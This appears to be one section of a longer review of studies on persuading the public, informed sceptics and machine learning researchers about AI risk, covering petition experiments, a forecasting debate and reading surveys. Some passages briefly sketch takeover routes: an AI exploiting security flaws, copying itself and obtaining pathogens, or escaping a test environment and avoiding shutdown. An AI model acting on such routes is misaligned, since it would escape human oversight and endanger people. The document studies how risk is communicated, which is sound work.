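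Campaigners may not have to choose a single AI risk to focus on. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, people rated their agreement with several positions on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 1.4 for a position focused on ethical problems and 1.2 for the view that AI poses significant danger, and people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. Clearer Thinking asked about 16 concerns, from job losses to plagiarism, and found that a single factor, general concern about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction didn't reliably lower people's ratings of immediate harms.

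These findings make it less likely that talking about one danger reduces concern about another, but they don't show that worry about jobs leads to worry about takeover. The most successful script in the focus groups run by Engagious started with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to the AI system that escaped its test environment, and ended with catastrophe. It is unclear whether the order helped, because Engagious reports no comparison with the same material in a different order.

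### From saying to signing

Battiston and colleagues came closest to measuring action. In October and November 2024, they surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Italy and randomly assigned them to read one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and the third balanced the two. People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they probably paid more attention than they would to a real politician.

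In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, persuading about one in five of the people who would otherwise have said no. That is a solid result for three paragraphs of text, although it looks small next to Wilson's 80%. The statement also made people more likely to mention job losses as a reason for intervening. This effect occurred mostly among those who had started out optimistic, so a warning can affect people who don't already agree with it.

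The effect on specific policies was less clear. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. Perhaps reading anything about AI and the economy makes people more inclined to endorse policies from a list. Similarly, reading an unrelated essay by Sean Carroll left many of Scott Alexander's participants more concerned about AI.

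Participants then chose whether to sign one of three real Change.org petitions, which were pessimistic, optimistic or balanced, like the statements. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on this share, while the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered it by about 3 percentage points. The paper's subtitle says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", but the experiment found this only for the optimistic and balanced statements. With groups of this size, it would usually have detected a rise of about 3.6 percentage points from the pessimistic statement, but it could have missed a smaller one.

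At the end of the survey, participants got a link to the petition they had chosen. Across all the groups, nearly 43% had said they would sign, but only about 3% of the sample did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. Some of the others may have disliked leaving the survey for another website, or wanted to finish and get paid. The researchers had hoped to offer the link as soon as people said they would sign, but the polling company didn't allow it. Even so, the gap is a good reason to be suspicious of any study that asks people what a message would make them do, including the MaxDiff test.

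Battiston and colleagues couldn't tell which signatures came from which group, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning changed how many people actually signed. Even with that information, if only 3% of people sign, a comparison of the pessimistic and control groups would usually miss a rise to less than about 4.3%.

The researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention. This is only weak evidence that the effect had disappeared. If the groups shrank in proportion, the follow-up could reliably detect only differences of at least about 7 percentage points, slightly more than the original effect, so it would probably have missed an effect that had fallen by half. Donald Trump had also won the US presidential election in the meantime and the German government had collapsed, so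 people had other things to think about.

Real campaigns can collect far more signatures than a survey, but they usually lack a comparison group. ARI's *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI Commission to oppose preemption* reports over 25,000 petitions against a federal override of state AI laws, and ARI's president says voters are mobilising over children, jobs and data centres. This shows that a campaign can get people to act on everyday harms, but not that those harms motivate people more than takeover does, because nobody ran the same campaign with a petition about extinction.

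An organisation with a large mailing list could make that comparison fairly easily by emailing a takeover scenario to a random half of its subscribers and an abstract argument to the other half. Both emails would ask readers to sign the same petition, with separate links to count the signatures from each half. Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% in the share who sign would take about 5,300 people in each half. Subscribers already care about the subject, so the result might not apply to sceptics, but the test would measure what people did after reading a scenario rather than what they said they would do.

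## Do detailed scenarios move experts and informed sceptics?

Someone who asks exactly how AI would kill everyone may already know a lot about the subject, so results from studies of the general public may not apply to them. In 2023, eleven well-informed sceptics spent eight weeks discussing AI risk with people who took it seriously. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

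### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute organised the debate after an earlier attempt had failed. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) had an incentive to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and neither group changed the other's views much. Scott Alexander objected that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, wasn't enough time.

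*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, which gave people much more time. The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two other experts) who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 people it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Most also questioned AI risk experts in three one-hour sessions. The two sides argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls.

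| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halved population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
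| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed almost entirely because the concerned group became less concerned. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the policy response to AI that spring, after GPT-4 came out. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one changed an estimate only to correct a typo. This is poor evidence that either side's arguments persuaded the other, though the study was small and chose participants because they disagreed. The sceptics had also taken part in the earlier tournament, so some may have changed their minds before giving their starting estimates.

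Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. Opponents often fail to change each other's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with a rival whether either of them had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, while the forecasters mostly had only each other's reasoning to consider.

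### Was a mechanism what the sceptics lacked?

Some sceptics did want a detailed scenario. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call by the alias Gus, said there had to be "a credible method of causing extinction". When the concerned participants listed the sceptics' best arguments, one included the "lack of very concrete story for everybody dying". But another concerned participant listed nearly the opposite argument, that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a bad basis for estimating its probability.

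The concerned group did offer mechanisms, usually in a few sentences. Vincent described an AI that finds unknown security flaws, copies itself, and uses the computers it captures to improve. It then makes a bioweapon through automated laboratories, or tricks people into sending it dangerous pathogens. Others preferred not to pick a method. Teshi, who put the chance of extinction at around 60%, said this wasn't a claim about any specific causal pathway, and Ume argued that a superintelligence would think of strategies no human could. None of the exchanges that Rosenberg and colleagues quote contains a scenario nearly as long as *AI 2027*, and nobody measured how Vincent's sketch affected a sceptic's estimate, so the project doesn't show whether a full scenario would have worked better.

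The arguments the sceptics listed as their best suggest that explaining how an AI could kill everyone would have addressed only some of their doubts. A scenario could address their view that killing everyone is very hard. But they also thought that a powerful AI might have no reason to do it, that people would put safeguards in place, that progress would take longer than the other side expected, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples.

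In one exchange, Flint, a sceptic, thought an AI would be more likely to subjugate people than to go to the trouble of exterminating them. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether it would matter if the AI could exterminate them with less than 0.1% of its resources, and Flint agreed that it would. Claire, another sceptic, had compared humanity to ants, which people mostly leave alone, but conceded that people might get rid of ants if doing so took that small a share of their resources. A scenario that describes how an AI could exterminate people with few resources might therefore move sceptics like these two.

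An AI would have to kill nearly everybody, because the project counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. The 91-word scenario in the first section ends with "most people" dead, which could fall far short of that. Claire pointed out that Iqaluit, a town in northern Canada, can be reached only by air or sea and would probably survive. Explaining how the AI would reach Iqaluit wouldn't settle the argument, because when the question was about killing 60% of humanity, the median sceptic still answered 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group.

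Blake, another sceptic, would be harder to persuade with a scenario. In a call with Wesley, from the concerned group, Blake accepted that AI might invent a super virus, doubted that current safeguards were sufficient, and didn't know whether better ones would arrive in time. Yet Blake's estimate was only about 0.2%, and Wesley couldn't see how these views fitted together. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for millions of outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. For someone who thinks this way, even a very good scenario describes only one of millions of possible futures.

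### The trouble with a long chain

Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other side was that extinction requires a long chain of things to go wrong. A detailed scenario may strengthen this objection, because each step it adds might not happen.

Suppose a sceptic gives a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100, a 5% chance that it has dangerous goals, a 10% chance that it could then kill practically everyone, and a 20% chance that people fail to stop it. (Only the 90% comes from the study.) Multiplying these gives 0.09%, close to the real sceptics' median. If a scenario completely convinces this person that such an AI could kill practically everyone, the 10% becomes 100%, but the total rises only to 0.9% because the other estimates haven't changed.

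That change would be almost invisible on a slider from 0 to 100. A study of informed sceptics should let them type small numbers, and it should compare ratios as well as percentage points, since a rise from 0.09% to 0.9% is tenfold but less than one percentage point.

A tenfold increase could also matter for policy. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. Gus called a 1% risk "a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity. Campaigners may not need to change such people's estimates to win their support for safety rules.

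Teshi answered the chain objection by arguing that survival also depends on several things going right. If that is the real disagreement, a writer might do better to sketch several independent routes to takeover than to describe one route in more detail. That would show the sceptic that blocking any single route isn't enough.

### What the sceptics said would change their minds

Many of the sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations. One question was about whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic's estimate would be 1% with such a finding and 0.1% without it, but the median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance of appearing. The sceptics' stated openness to demonstrations fits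 the Engagious focus groups, where a real incident had more effect than warnings from executives.

People aren't always right about what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but several later lowered those estimates because policymakers had started paying attention.

Who presents a scenario also seems to matter. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would become more worried. Nine sceptics considered whether prominent alignment researchers might halve their estimates, and seven of them said it would make no difference to them. Such researchers may therefore be poor messengers for this audience, even with a good scenario.

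AI has also progressed faster than some of these groups initially forecast. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites another forecast that was off by more than a decade. Sceptics who mainly doubted the speed of progress have therefore had good reason to reconsider since 2023, even if they haven't read any scenarios.

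### What machine learning researchers like to read

Vael Gates and Collin Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave about 28 researchers the same eight short readings and talks on AI safety, in the same order. They had picked the researchers at random from people who had published at major machine learning conferences. The material took about three and a half hours to get through, and the researchers rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each piece, agreed with it and learned from it.

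Technical pieces written by and for machine learning researchers did best. Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* came first, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. Participants complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. None of the eight pieces appears to have been a takeover scenario, so the study shows that these researchers preferred technical writing to philosophical arguments, but not whether they would prefer it to scenarios.

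The survey also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the post pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly mention existential risk, so researchers may have liked them because there was little to disagree with. But a talk by Gates came second, and it discussed alignment and existential risk throughout. The talk may have done well because Gates had interviewed around 100 AI researchers and described their reactions to the arguments, so the audience could hear its own objections discussed. Gates also ran the survey, which may have helped the talk's ranking.

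Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes closer to testing a scenario. Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts: an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Field describes the Aschenbrenner excerpt as a vivid, emotionally resonant scenario set in the near future. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

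None of the texts had a significant effect, and the scenario's readers responded much like the *WIRED* readers. The experiment is too small to support Field's suggestion that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive. Of 111 participants, 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. By the formula in the first section, an experiment with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 SD or more, which would be a very large effect for a short text.

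Readers found Russell's argument the most plausible and convincing of the four. But this wasn't a matched comparison between an argument and a takeover scenario, because Russell is a famous AI researcher and *Situational Awareness* is mostly about how fast AI will improve and who will control it. Some complaints do sound like reactions to a scenario. One expert saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending trends on a graph.

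### Old arguments or the wrong premise?

Informed people might resist scenarios because they have already considered the arguments. Someone who has thought about AI takeover for years and settled on a probability of 0.1% learns little from hearing the arguments again. This would explain why none of the ten self-described experts at the Harvard talk raised their estimate, and why the As-If Machine generally had weaker effects on people who knew the topic.

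This explanation fits machine learning researchers less well. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with almost any goal have reason to preserve themselves and gather resources, or knew only the name. (The abstract's figure of 21% for those who had heard of it counts only those who knew it at least fairly well.) The 63% can't have fully weighed an argument they hadn't met, though some may have known the idea under another name. Experts who knew more about these concepts were more worried, perhaps because the arguments had persuaded them, or because worried people read more about safety.

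The other explanation is that scenarios address the wrong premise. They show how AI could kill people, which doesn't answer sceptics who doubt that it would try to. This fits the forecasters better, because several of the premises they said they doubted had nothing to do with how it could do so. Both explanations could be true of the same person.

An experiment could test whether sceptics are hard to persuade because they already know the arguments, because scenarios address premises they already accept, or because they distrust the source. Researchers would ask each sceptic how likely they think each step of a scenario is, then randomly assign some to read a new argument about a step they accept and others a familiar argument about the step they doubt most. If familiarity is the problem, the new argument should move them more. If scenarios address the wrong premises, the familiar argument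 should move them more. If neither argument works, the problem may be distrust, which researchers could check by crediting some texts to a superforecaster who really endorses them.

An AI system could write a separate text for each sceptic, which would be slow for people to do. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a conversation with an AI, using evidence tailored to each person's belief, produced a large and lasting fall in belief in conspiracy theories. The same method would let researchers address each person's specific doubts about an AI takeover, although these doubts are very different from conspiracy beliefs and there is far less hard evidence about the future. Researchers could also try it with legislators and their staff, whom none of these studies set out to recruit.
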